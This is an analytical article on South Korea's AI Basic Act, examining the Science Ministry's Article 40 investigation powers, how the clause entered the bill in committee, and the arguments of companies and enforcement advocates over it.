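# South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Dispute over the Science Ministry's Investigation Powers

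## What Article 40 allows the ministry to do

South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence, passed the National Assembly on 26 December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its formal title is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, so many English-language writers call it the AI Framework Act. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) counts it as the world's first "horizontal" AI law to take full effect, meaning one that sets common rules for AI in every sector instead of leaving each sector to its own regulator. The European Union passed its AI Act earlier but has brought it into force in stages.

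Regulation is only part of the statute. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, divides it into national strategy, industrial support (research money, training data, data centres, help for startups) and regulation. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has a leading part in all three. It draws up the national AI plan, runs support programmes and enforces the rules, so it can also visit a startup it supports and ask for its records.

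Article 40 gives the Science Ministry its power to investigate. Legislators added the article late in the bill's passage, and it soon became one of the Act's most disputed provisions.

### Who owes what

The Act's duties fall on "AI business operators". *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, divides these into companies that develop and provide AI and companies that offer products or services using AI developed by others. Foreign companies also count if their AI affects the Korean market or Korean users. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter on the content industry from the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, puts OpenAI and the search company Naver in the first group and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service using other firms' models, in the second. Someone who only uses the output, such as a filmmaker using OpenAI's video generator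 Sora, is a user and has no duties under the Act.

MSIT defines "user" broadly. Park explains that under the ministry's guidelines, a company that screens job applicants with AI it bought is also a user, even though it is the one rejecting applicants. The firms that built or resold the software are the operators, and they are the ones the ministry can investigate under Article 40.

Operators have three main sets of duties, one of which is transparency under Article 31. An operator must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, mark generative output as AI-made, and clearly disclose realistic fake sound, images or video. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a label people can plainly recognise. Operators need not give some or all of these notices where the use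 of AI is obvious or where they use the AI only for internal business.

Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to MSIT. It applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, use cutting-edge technology, and could broadly affect life, safety or basic rights. In early 2026 Park found no Korean model at that level.

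Article 34 covers high-impact AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists fields including energy supply, medical devices, hiring, loan assessment, transport and the grading of schoolchildren. Providers must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. They must also assign people to oversee the systems and keep documents showing that they have met these duties. MSIT interprets the category narrowly, and said in January 2026 that few uses beyond highly automated cars currently fell within it. Transparency is therefore the main day-to-day duty for most Korean AI companies.

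### From suspicion to inspection

MSIT may open a fact-finding investigation when it finds or suspects a violation, or when somebody reports a violation or files a complaint. Critics of the clause think reports and complaints make it far too easy to open an investigation.

According to Future of Privacy Forum, the power covers only the notification and labelling rules for generative AI output, the safety rules for very large systems, and the standards for high-impact AI. That list does not include the duty to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, or the duty of large foreign firms to appoint a representative in South Korea.

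Press coverage has sometimes described the grounds for an investigation more broadly. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*, from April 2025, listed undisclosed sources of training data among them. But the closest duty, in Article 34, is to include an overview of training data in the explanation plan for high-impact AI, which a startup that makes a drawing app does not have to write.

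Once a case is open, MSIT can compel the company to hand over relevant data. It can also send officials to the premises to examine business records, operational documents and other material. Both powers are discretionary, and the ministry can settle a case from documents without visiting the company.

Officials must follow South Korea's Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, which applies to every ministry and was not written with AI in mind. It limits an inspection to what its purpose requires and ordinarily requires seven days' written notice to the company, with exceptions such as a risk that the company will destroy evidence. Companies worry most about what data MSIT can request. ITIF saw no clear limits on these requests and wanted the enforcement decree, the presidential decree that fills in the AI Basic Act's details, to confine them to what officials need to check compliance.

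The draft decree that MSIT issued in September 2025 was more modest, allowing the ministry to decline to investigate when it already had enough evidence, or when it judged a complaint frivolous or meant to obstruct officials' work. Both exceptions leave the judgement with MSIT, so a company that thinks a complaint is malicious has to persuade the ministry.

If the investigation confirms a violation, MSIT can issue a corrective order under the article's third paragraph, requiring the company to stop the violation and correct it. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a client note from an American law firm, adds that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could harm a company with one product much more than any fine in the Act.

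### Surveys and searches

Article 38 provides for surveys whose Korean name is easily confused with that of Article 40's investigations. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which publishes English versions of Korean statutes, translates Article 38's 실태조사 as "fact-finding surveys" and Article 40's 사실조사 as "fact-finding investigations". The surveys are statistical. ITIF describes them as covering the industry's size, revenues, workforce, facilities and investment, which the government uses to make policy. A company can be included in a survey without being suspected of anything, and a survey cannot result in a corrective order.

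An Article 40 investigation also differs from a criminal search. Police and prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant for a search, and can then carry it out by force. MSIT's inspectors are civil servants who check compliance with duties whose breach is not a crime, and neither Future of Privacy Forum nor ITIF describes any power to enter by force. The Act's one criminal penalty protects businesses. As ITIF reads Article 42, a person who leaks a business's secrets learned while carrying out duties under the Act faces up to three years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 30 million won.

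### What MSIT can fine

Article 43 caps administrative fines at 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and these fines do not result in a criminal record. How a company comes to be fined depends on which duty it has broken.

| Breach | What MSIT can do first |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31(1)) | Fine |
| Output not labelled as AI-generated (Article 31(2) and (3)) | Corrective order |
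| Safety duties for very large systems not met (Article 32) | Corrective order |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI missing (Article 34) | Corrective order |
| Large foreign firm without a domestic representative (Article 36) | Fine |
| Corrective order disobeyed (Article 40(3)) | Fine |

For the duties that Article 40 covers, MSIT can fine a company only after establishing a violation, issuing an order and finding that the company has disobeyed it. A company that breaks the labelling rule therefore pays no fine if it fixes the problem when ordered to.

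Sources disagree on whether a company can be fined for refusing an inspection. Cooley lists "refusing government inspections" among the finable acts. Future of Privacy Forum and ITIF list only three such acts: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. The Korean law firm BKL names the same three, citing Article 43(1). A lawyer's summary in Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* shows how the confusion could arise. It mentions the investigation and the order together, then attaches the fine to a failure to comply "with this", which could mean either.

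The three matching lists are the better guide, especially since ITIF and BKL link theirs directly to Article 43. Under the AI Basic Act, companies cannot be fined just for turning inspectors away. The investigation power is therefore weaker than many of its critics assume, though few small companies would want to refuse an inspection by the ministry that regulates them.

The National Assembly amended the Act shortly before it took effect, but the amendment does not seem to have changed any of this. The amending law, promulgated on 20 January 2026, dealt mostly with promotion and governance. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide from the international law firm DLA Piper, mentions a renamed and enlarged national AI committee, a definition of training data and a legal basis for AI research institutes. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) adds support for specialists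 and measures to get public bodies using AI. Neither mentions Article 40, which keeps its number and title in the amended Act. Park cites the amended version and still places the corrective order in Article 40's third paragraph, with the same ceiling on fines.

### A complaint about an unlabelled clip

Suppose a ten-person company in Seoul runs a website that generates short videos from written prompts. A customer makes a realistic clip of a newsreader announcing that a bank has failed. The clip has no visible label and spreads, and a viewer complains to MSIT. The steps below follow the Act itself and leave aside the grace period, in which MSIT has deferred fines and most investigations for at least a year from 22 January 2026.

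MSIT has to work out who, if anyone, owed a duty. The startup did, since it provides a generative AI service, whether it trained the model itself or licensed one. The customer who posted the clip is probably just a user, so the complaint falls to the startup even if the customer caused all the trouble. The startup has no duties under Article 32, because its model is far too small, or under Article 34, because making videos is not a high-impact use, so the only duty left to consider is labelling.

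The ministry then decides whether to investigate, since a complaint allows an investigation but does not require one. Under the exceptions in the 2025 draft, officials could drop the matter if they thought a rival had sent the complaint to make trouble. They could also skip the investigation if they already had the evidence they needed. That is less likely here than it looks, because officials can tell from the clip that the label is missing now, but not whether it was there when the file left the startup's servers.

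So MSIT asks for documents. The useful ones would be the original file, the export settings and any logs showing how the system applied labels that day. If the customer cropped the label out, the startup has a decent, though perhaps incomplete, answer. Asia Business Daily reported that at a meeting with MSIT in April 2025, a startup representative complained that under the draft rules of the time, an AI video-editing firm could bear full liability even after a film company had removed its watermark. A realistic newsreader needs a disclosure that people can recognise, but if the customer had made a cartoon dragon, an invisible watermark would have satisfied the Act, and the viewer's complaint would fail even though the viewer saw no label.

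If the documents leave doubts, MSIT may send officials to the office, normally after written notice. They could look at business records and how the labelling works in practice. If the founder refuses to let them in, MSIT cannot fine her for that, but officials can still reach a finding from the clip and the files they already hold.

If investigators find that the startup's system never put visible labels on realistic video, MSIT may issue a corrective order and has some choice over its terms. It might tell the company to add a visible label to all such output by a certain date, or to stop exporting realistic clips until it has done so. If the company complies, the case closes without a fine, even though the company violated the Act.

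If the company ignores the order, MSIT can fine it up to 30 million won. MSIT can also fine the company without first issuing an order if officials find during the investigation that the website never told customers they were using generative AI, which breaches the advance-notice duty.

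## How the clause was added to the bill

Whether the Science Ministry should have the power in Article 40 is a separate question from whether the National Assembly adopted it properly. A supporter of inspections could still think legislators voted on them too quickly. The complaint about procedure depends on what legislators had in front of them in the autumn of 2024 and how long they spent on it.

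### Nineteen bills and one hearing

South Korean legislators first proposed an AI law in July 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee of the previous National Assembly approved a version, but the full Assembly never voted on it and it lapsed when the term ended in May 2024. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee et al., 2025), written for two South Korean digital rights groups, calls the approval hasty and says MSIT was effectively directing the bill's content.

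The new Assembly started again with many drafts. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists the 19 bills that were combined into the Act: five from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides.

It is less clear how much legislators discussed them. *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*, a November 2024 article in Asia Economy, which publishes Asia Business Daily, said the two sides had held only one related discussion, on 3 September, before a subcommittee approved the merged bill. That slightly understates the discussion, because the Assembly's science committee also held a public hearing on 24 September, and the two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on the law on 13 November, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. Chang and colleagues count two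 subcommittee meetings, which fits the newspaper's figure if the first was on 3 September.

Enforcement came up at the hearing, two months before legislators saw Article 40. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) quotes no one on inspections, but it reports that Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog group, told legislators that an AI law would need effective enforcement measures. Others wanted a more limited law. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG's AI research institute recommended a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could refine later, and the law professor Choi Kyung-jin wanted only the most basic principles.

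None of the earlier drafts seems to have contained the clause. In *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), PSPD and three other civic groups reviewed the 11 bills pending on 31 October. They complained that no bill penalised companies for breaking their duties on high-risk AI, and that the power to recommend compliance, which three bills gave the science minister, was too weak. They didn't mention any power to investigate, and they would probably have noticed one, since weak enforcement was one of their main complaints. However, their review left out eight of the 19 bills, and one of those could conceivably have had a similar clause.

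### The meeting of 21 November

The bill subcommittee met at 10 a.m. on 21 November and, over five hours, approved the AI Basic Act, a Digital Inclusion Act and the repeal of a law on mobile phone subsidies. Asia Economy reported that MSIT added Article 40 that day and that members passed it without much discussion. This account comes from the newspaper and an anonymous aide, not from the subcommittee's minutes.

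From 18 to 20 November, the science committee held a confirmation hearing for the nominee to run KBS, the public broadcaster. Some legislators' offices started preparing for the subcommittee only after that hearing ended, and worked through the night. One aide complained that the committee's constant fights over broadcasting pushed policy aside. Others on the committee said they had not expected the AI bill to go through so soon.

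The later stages also went quickly. The full science committee approved the bill on 26 November. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and then withdrew it, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks other committees' bills before they reach the floor, approved the AI bill on 17 December. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, five weeks after Article 40 was added.

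### What deepfakes had to do with it

MSIT told legislators that it wanted the clause for investigating problems such as deepfake crimes, a reasonable worry that civic groups had been raising in September. But the text does not limit investigations to deepfakes. For example, a company that makes software for self-driving cars could face an inspection over its risk plan.

The explanation also fits awkwardly with who commits deepfake crimes. A person who makes a fake sexual video of a classmate is normally just a user, so the case falls to the police, not to MSIT under Article 40. The ministry can investigate whether the company behind the tool labelled its output properly, which may well help in a deepfake case but is narrower than investigating the crime.

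If Article 40 had been meant only for deepfakes, the drafters could have limited it to the labelling rule for realistic fakes in Article 31(3). The ministry's use of "such as" suggests that it may have meant deepfakes only as an example. But a legislator who heard that explanation on the day and had no time to study the text could easily have thought the power was much narrower than it was.

### Who objected, and to what

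Park Jun-tae, a People Power Party legislator, objected to the clause in the Judiciary Committee on 17 December. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, he said that the merged bill contained new material on fact-finding investigations, and that adding content absent from the original text was "not a desirable legislative direction". In the English version of the article, he compares the bill with "existing laws", but his mention of the original text suggests that he meant the bills the committee had merged.

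Park, a member of the ruling party, was objecting to something his own government's ministry had asked for. He had some reason to be surprised. According to Chang and colleagues, every People Power Party legislator signed the bill led by Jung Jeom-sik, which was in effect the government's proposal, and the investigation power was among the changes from that bill. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered other members' questions about military AI and copyright that morning, mostly by saying that later laws could deal with those issues, but Asia Economy reports no answer to Park.

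The anonymous aide, who worked for a member of the science committee, went further, telling the newspaper that the state could now investigate companies arbitrarily, that such strong regulation contradicted a law meant to promote the AI industry, and that there had been no discussion. Only the complaint about the lack of discussion concerns legislative procedure. The claim about arbitrary investigations is exaggerated, because MSIT needs grounds to begin an investigation and must follow rules in carrying it out.

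PSPD disliked the process for nearly the opposite reason. On 22 November, the day after the subcommittee vote, it questioned whether legislators could have discussed the bill properly in "only one or two non-transparent reviews". The group objected that the bill had no sanctions against "prohibited AI", meaning technologies that harm human dignity, peace and safety.

The committee may have left out a ban on certain AI uses for reasons other than haste. Asia Economy attributes the omission to industry's fear of excessive regulation. Chang and colleagues add that the government opposed a ban, arguing that only the European Union had one and that it could hold back the industry. Of the 11 bills that PSPD and its allies reviewed in October, only Kwon Chil-seung's banned any AI, and it left the list of banned uses to a presidential decree. The committee might well have left the ban out even with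 another month, though PSPD would have had a chance to argue for it.

Critics of the legislative process disagreed about Article 40. Chang and colleagues thought the Assembly had rushed the Act, but they listed the new investigation power as one of its improvements.

### Does the argument from procedure work?

None of the critics set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Article 40 was new, in that the bills the committee merged did not contain it.
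2. It is a weighty power, since it lets officials enter a company's premises and examine its records.
3. Legislators barely debated it.
4. A weighty new power that legislators have barely debated lacks legitimacy.

The first premise is probably true, given Park's remarks and the October review. The second seems fair. The evidence for the third is limited, but the clause appeared and passed within a five-hour meeting on several bills, so it cannot have been debated much.

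The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) would presumably dispute the third premise. Its press release on the final vote (MSIT, 2024) said the Act followed more than four years of gathering opinions and debate. Asia Economy compared South Korea with the European Union, where the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and negotiators did not reach a deal until December 2023. Neither timescale is much use for judging how long the clause was debated. The four years were spent on whether to have an AI law and what kind, and MSIT added the clause only in the last five weeks. The press release goes through the Act's main articles but leaves out Article 40.

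The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. One reply to it is that committees routinely add text to bills. *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), the Ministry of Government Legislation's handbook on lawmaking, describes the device the science committee used, called a committee alternative. The committee discards the bills before it and proposes its own in the chair's name. It can rewrite the content completely as long as it keeps the original purpose, and the handbook lists changing provisions that the original bill did not touch as one occasion for using an alternative. The Assembly's practice therefore allows what Park described.

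An alternative is not supposed to change the purpose of the original bills. Most of those bills already placed duties on companies that used high-risk AI, and many had "trust" in their titles, so checking whether companies meet such duties is well within their purpose. This answers a better objection that could be made from the aide's remark about promoting industry, which is that the clause changed the bills' purpose.

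According to the handbook, a new bill normally gets at least 15 days of public notice, a written review by the committee's expert staff, a general debate and a public hearing before it reaches the subcommittee. Article 40 was added after these steps. A committee does not repeat them for its own alternative because it is assumed to have examined the text enough already. That assumption is hard to justify for Article 40, which was only a few hours old.

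The remaining safeguard was that a committee must read a bill for a new law article by article, and cannot vote to skip the reading as it can for a minor amendment. If the science committee followed this rule, someone read Article 40 to the members before they approved it. The minutes would show whether anyone asked a question.

The clause's later approval by the Judiciary Committee and the full Assembly, which its defenders can also cite, is weaker evidence for their case than it seems. Since 2021 the National Assembly Act has expressly limited the Judiciary Committee to reviewing a bill's structure and wording. The committee can look for constitutional problems, conflicts with other laws and bad drafting, but it could not have removed Article 40 just because members thought inspections were bad policy. According to the handbook, bills from standing committees almost never meet an objection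 in the full Assembly, and most laws are practically settled by then. The Assembly also voted on the AI bill only twelve days after the impeachment. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, says the bill passed without partisan disagreement and was presented as cooperation for people's livelihoods.

The full science committee's vote on 26 November is much better evidence of consent. The committee could still have changed the policy, and Asia Economy had published its article about the clause the day before. Asia Economy's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* reports that the committee passed the bill by agreement between the parties. Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party member whose own bill would only have let the minister recommend compliance, had already welcomed the merged version, according to Asia Economy's *Joincheol Jo*. Members had five days to object to Article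 40, and any objections they had did not hold up the bill.

Companies were not objecting much either. On 17 December, Asia Economy's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* mentioned the ministry's power to investigate, but reported that the industry was mostly pleased that the uncertainty was ending. One industry official said there was little disagreement because the Act contained "only basic content". Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, wanted the Act passed quickly. A legislator reading this could reasonably have concluded that few people minded the clause, though companies may not yet have understood its implications. By the following April, startups were complaining to MSIT about the Act's rules, but changing the clause itself would then have required amending the law.

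The fourth premise is therefore too strong. The Assembly had the authority to add Article 40, and no reporting on the votes shows that it broke its own rules. Critics can fairly say that legislators gave a serious power very little scrutiny, which is a good reason to review it. But a review would not necessarily change the result, since a committee could debate the same clause for a week and then pass it unchanged.

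## The case against the power and the replies

Companies said little against Article 40 before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Five days after it passed, on 31 December 2024, the Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade group, published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the association complained that the act imposed vague duties and heavy paperwork, gave companies too little support, and set conditions for opening an investigation that were far too easy to meet.

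Over the next year the association's chairman and several startups added to this. Together, their points are that officials can investigate on flimsy grounds, that an investigation is a heavy burden on a small company even if it has done nothing wrong, and that founders will therefore avoid building things that might attract one.

### A complaint as grounds for a visit

The association said that a "simple complaint" is enough under the AI Basic Act, while other laws require more. The newspaper's account doesn't name those laws. The Personal Information Protection Act is the obvious one to check, since many AI companies handle personal data and already have to obey it.

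Article 63 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023 version, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute) lets the privacy regulator demand documents when it finds or suspects a violation, or when somebody reports one or files a complaint. Article 40 of the AI Basic Act has the same grounds. The privacy law also covers any other case that a presidential decree lists as necessary to protect people's data. So if the association meant that a complaint should not be enough to open a case, the privacy law is a precedent against its position.

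Privacy officials, however, may enter a company's premises only if it has failed to hand over documents or the regulator believes it has broken the law. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can send inspectors on the basis of the complaint. A law-abiding startup that answers the privacy regulator promptly can expect to keep its officials out of the office, but MSIT could still choose to inspect it. The association therefore has a good point about entry to premises, though its argument was broader than that.

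The privacy law is tougher in other ways. Since 2023 the regulator has not needed a complaint or suspicion to inspect companies it considers especially prone to data breaches. It can also impose surcharges of up to 3 percent of a company's total sales, while fines under the AI Basic Act are capped at 30 million won.

Some Korean laws let officials enter premises on much weaker grounds. The Cosmetics Act, quoted in the Ministry of Government Legislation's statute-drafting guide, *법령 입안·심사 기준* (2026), lets the food and drug safety minister send officials into any place that handles cosmetics whenever he thinks it necessary. The competition authority has similar freedom, according to Shin & Kim.

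| Law | What officials need before entering a company's premises |
|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Act | Documents withheld, or a company regarded as having broken the law |
| AI Basic Act | A violation found or suspected, a report, or a complaint |
| Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act | The authority's view that a visit is necessary to enforce the Act |
| Cosmetics Act | The minister's view that a visit is necessary |

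Article 40 therefore falls in the middle. A critic could fairly reply that a missing AI label is not much like bad cosmetics, which injure people, or cartels, which hide their records. That makes the privacy law the best comparison, and its rules on entry are stricter than Article 40's.

Korean laws also differ in what happens when a company refuses an inspection. According to the drafting guide, laws usually punish people who obstruct an inspection, normally with an administrative fine. The Telecommunications Business Act, whose Article 51 also provides for "fact-finding investigations", has a separate article on charges for companies that disobey an order to submit materials, according to KLRI's list of its articles. Since the AI Basic Act has no fine for obstructing an inspection, MSIT can enter a company's premises fairly easily by Korean standards but can do unusually little if the company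 refuses.

The Framework Act on Administrative Investigations also gives companies limited protection. The drafting guide describes it as a law that restrains investigations rather than authorising them. The Act requires inspectors to carry identification, but they do not need a warrant, because the constitution's warrant rule is usually read as covering only criminal procedure.

A company also can't count on the seven days' notice. In August 2026 Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported that the competition authority was relying on the exception to the notice rule to defend its inspection of the retailer Coupang. A startup accused of leaving labels off its videos would probably still get the notice.

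Jeon Su-bong (2025), in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a report for the free-market think tank Center for Free Enterprise, goes further than the privacy law by proposing that MSIT have reasonable suspicion and evidence before any investigation, and follow due process. The law on administrative investigations already provides much of the due process. The demand for evidence is harder to accept because the evidence is often in the company's own logs, and many cases would never start if officials needed evidence before they could ask for those logs. Jeon's test would make more sense as a condition for entering a company's offices.

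### False reports from competitors

On 25 February 2025 the association's chairman, Park Sung-ho, testified at a hearing of the Assembly's science committee. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* described the worry that, under Article 40 as it stood then, a competitor could file a false report or the government could inspect a company because of a simple complaint. The remark about competitors is the reporter's, though later accounts sometimes credit it to Park. Park noted that MSIT had promised to use the power "only within the minimum scope", and asked legislators to ensure it did not infringe companies' rights.

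The worry is reasonable because a rival can file a complaint with almost no effort, and answering it could take much of a small company's time. Labelling complaints are also easy to invent, since anyone can crop a label out of a video and send MSIT the result.

However, a false report does not force MSIT to act. The ministry can ask the complainant for the original file, examine the service from the outside, or send the company two or three questions. A rival can waste a startup's time only if officials take the complaint seriously, so a lot depends on how well they recognize false complaints.

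MSIT's promise of "minimum scope" mostly repeats the law on administrative investigations, which already requires officials to keep each inquiry to the minimum necessary. The promise would add something if it meant that MSIT would investigate rarely, but even then it would not bind a later minister. By January 2026 the ministry had become more specific. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act* reported that the ministry would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. A rival's complaint about a cartoon would not qualify.

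### What an investigation costs

The best argument against the power is probably that startups, unlike large companies, don't have legal teams, so they would have to pull people off other work to answer a malicious complaint. A startup representative made this argument at a meeting with MSIT in April 2025 and, according to Asia Business Daily, said this alone "could destroy a startup in an instant".

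An investigation does burden a small company more than a large one. If a request for labelling records occupies two employees for two weeks, a ten-person startup loses about a tenth of its working time that month, while a company with a thousand employees loses about a thousandth. Neither gets the time back if MSIT finds nothing wrong.

Whether this would deter anybody depends on how likely an investigation is and how bad it would be. If a founder puts the chance at one in a hundred each year and expects to lose a tenth of a month's work, her expected loss is a thousandth of a month's work a year, which would hardly make her drop a product. If she believes an investigation could finish the company, the same chance is worth worrying about. So the argument requires something like the representative's stronger claim. But a request for documents does not normally destroy a business, though a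 long inspection just before a funding round might.

Large companies complain about inspections too. In 2020 Yoo Hwan-ik of the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, said that an agency sees each investigation as a single case, while a company may have to go through several. His remarks, in The Asia Business Daily's *Government Administrative Investigations Still Burden Companies... Need for Improvement*, were not about AI, but they suggest that Article 40's burden on a company depends partly on how many other regulators are already inspecting it.

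The argument from cost also applies to every other law a startup has to obey. It is a good reason for MSIT to send small companies shorter requests and give them longer deadlines. It would justify having no investigations only if the AI Basic Act's duties mattered much less than those in other laws, and few critics have argued that they do.

### Vague duties

If companies can't tell what the law requires, officials can in good faith suspect almost any of them of breaking it. The association complained that the Act gave no specific standard for high-impact AI, and the law professor Choi Kyung-jin told the February hearing that the problem was uncertain concepts such as "significant impact".

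In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI companies by Startup Alliance, a startup support organisation, only 2 percent had a plan for complying with the Act. Critics cite this figure more often than any other. The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reports that 48.5 percent did not know the details and were unprepared, and another 48.5 percent knew of the law but were not responding adequately. That works out at two companies with a plan and 49 in each of the other groups.

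Press accounts of the survey do not explain how Startup Alliance chose the companies, so the 2 percent may not hold for Korean AI companies in general. MSIT published its guidelines only the day before the Act took effect in January 2026, so a careful company could still have been waiting for them in December. The reported answers also concern readiness and do not show how many companies feared an investigation or changed their plans because of one.

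The enquiries to MSIT's support desk are better evidence that the confusion lasted. The Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) reported that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026. Of these, 212 (46 percent) concerned transparency and 117 (25 percent) concerned high-impact AI.

Many of the questions seem to be about real gaps in the rules. MSIT's guidelines let a company use an invisible watermark if it also tells users at least once, in text or speech, that the output is AI-made. A legal expert told the newspaper that the Act does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks, which adds to the confusion. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact", and wanted the test set in binding law instead of a ministry notice.

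A company can ask MSIT to confirm whether its system is high-impact, as IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* notes. This should help honest companies, but some are reluctant to ask. The Asia Business Daily reported that startups found it hard to give the support desk internal and technical material, and one representative said smaller companies found it hardest. MSIT both runs the desk and conducts investigations. The newspaper does not say that fear of investigation caused the reluctance, but it probably played a part.

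Still, vagueness is mainly a fault in the Act's duties. Companies would not know whether their systems were high-impact even if MSIT had no power to investigate. Clearer rules from MSIT would leave officials less room to suspect violations, and companies would worry less about Article 40 even if its text stayed the same.

### Reputation

An investigation might also hurt a company that is never fined, because customers could hear about it and investors would probably ask about it. A baseless complaint could then cause lasting harm, which would considerably strengthen the case against Article 40. But as reported in the press, neither the association's paper nor Park Sung-ho's testimony includes this argument, and the startup representatives in April talked about time and staff instead.

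How much an investigation would harm a company depends on whether the public learns of it. The privacy law lets its regulator publish corrective orders and fines, and make a company announce its own, once the regulator has reached a decision. A similar rule for MSIT would keep a company's name out of the news while officials were still checking a complaint. The concern would be much more serious if MSIT announced investigations as it opened them.

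### What the startup groups have said

The Korea Startup Forum is a separate organisation from Startup Alliance, which ran the survey. The Forum's executive director, Choi Jiyeong, spoke on 6 January 2026 at a roundtable that Startup Alliance held with the legislator Hwang Jeonga. In The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*, Choi says that startups often lack the people and resources to deal with new rules, and asks for clear standards and support to lower the cost of compliance. Her reported remarks do not address the investigation power in Article 40.

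On this evidence, the Forum wanted a clearer and cheaper law but did not oppose inspections. It may have taken a stronger position elsewhere.

The other speakers quoted from the roundtable did not mention investigations either. Jung Jieun, who runs KODIT, objected to holding AI businesses responsible when users remove watermarks. Lee Hoyoung of Toonsquare complained that the lines between users, service providers and developers were unclear. Two weeks before the Act took effect, these founders were more worried about what they had to do than about who might check their compliance. MSIT's talk of a grace period may have calmed them by then.

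### The case for being able to check

Supporters of enforcement begin by arguing that the Act's penalties are too weak. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Seeking Balance Between Industry Innovation and Social Risk* (2026), written for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Seungmin Helen Lee argues that a fine of 30 million won would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, about two thousand times as much. Lee wants South Korea to raise its penalties and phase in enforcement. Chang and colleagues also think the penalties are too weak, and add that the Act gives people harmed by AI too few rights and remedies.

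Neither work argues for site visits in particular. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, comes closer when it explains that the investigation power is there to make the law effective. The fuller argument is roughly that, since a corrective order has to come before any fine here, a company that means to obey the order can expect to pay nothing for a first violation, however serious. Its reason to comply beforehand is the chance that MSIT will notice the violation and make the company change its product, and MSIT would seldom notice without a way to check.

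This works better for some duties than for others. Anyone can see that a realistic video has no label, but nobody outside a company, including the applicants it rejects, can see whether its hiring system has a proper risk plan or whether the staff assigned to oversee the system really do. Without investigations, enforcement of the rules on high-impact AI would therefore depend mostly on companies' own accounts of their compliance.

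The burden of being investigated complicates this argument because it helps deter violations, as fines do elsewhere. A large company that is not worried about a 30 million won fine may still want to avoid weeks of questions from the ministry. But investigations are a poor substitute for fines because they also burden innocent companies, and small companies most of all. Supporters of enforcement who take this problem seriously should probably prefer higher fines for proven violations and a lighter procedure for finding them. Lee's proposal includes at least the higher fines.

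Investigations can't make up for duties that the Act lacks, either. Lee's example is Grok, the xAI model that in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The Act would require a watermark on the images but would not otherwise protect the people in them, so the only violation an MSIT investigation could find would be a missing watermark.

### Has the power done any harm yet?

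Most of the harm in this dispute is predicted. Companies warned about what could happen if a rival complained or an official misread a vague rule, much of this before the Act took effect. In press reports of their arguments, no company cites a case of a firm dropping or delaying a product because of Article 40.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the LG research head from the 2024 hearing, was science minister by October 2025. The Asia Business Daily reported that he told legislators AI startups felt "significant pressure" over investigations. This is useful evidence of worry because it comes from the minister in charge of the power, but it does not show that any startup gave up a project.

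Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance came closest to describing a change in behaviour. She told The Asia Business Daily that startups increasingly treated their technology as high-impact from the start, to be safe, and developed it more cautiously. If so, the Act is slowing some companies down. But she gave no figures, and she attributed the caution to doubt about what counts as high-impact. Companies would have much the same reason for caution if MSIT could only send letters, not investigate.

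Lee's review of the Act's implementation, published in July 2026, mentions no investigation under Article 40, though there may have been some. MSIT had also put off most investigations from the day the Act took effect. A lack of reported investigations in the first year therefore doesn't show whether the power is harmless in normal use.

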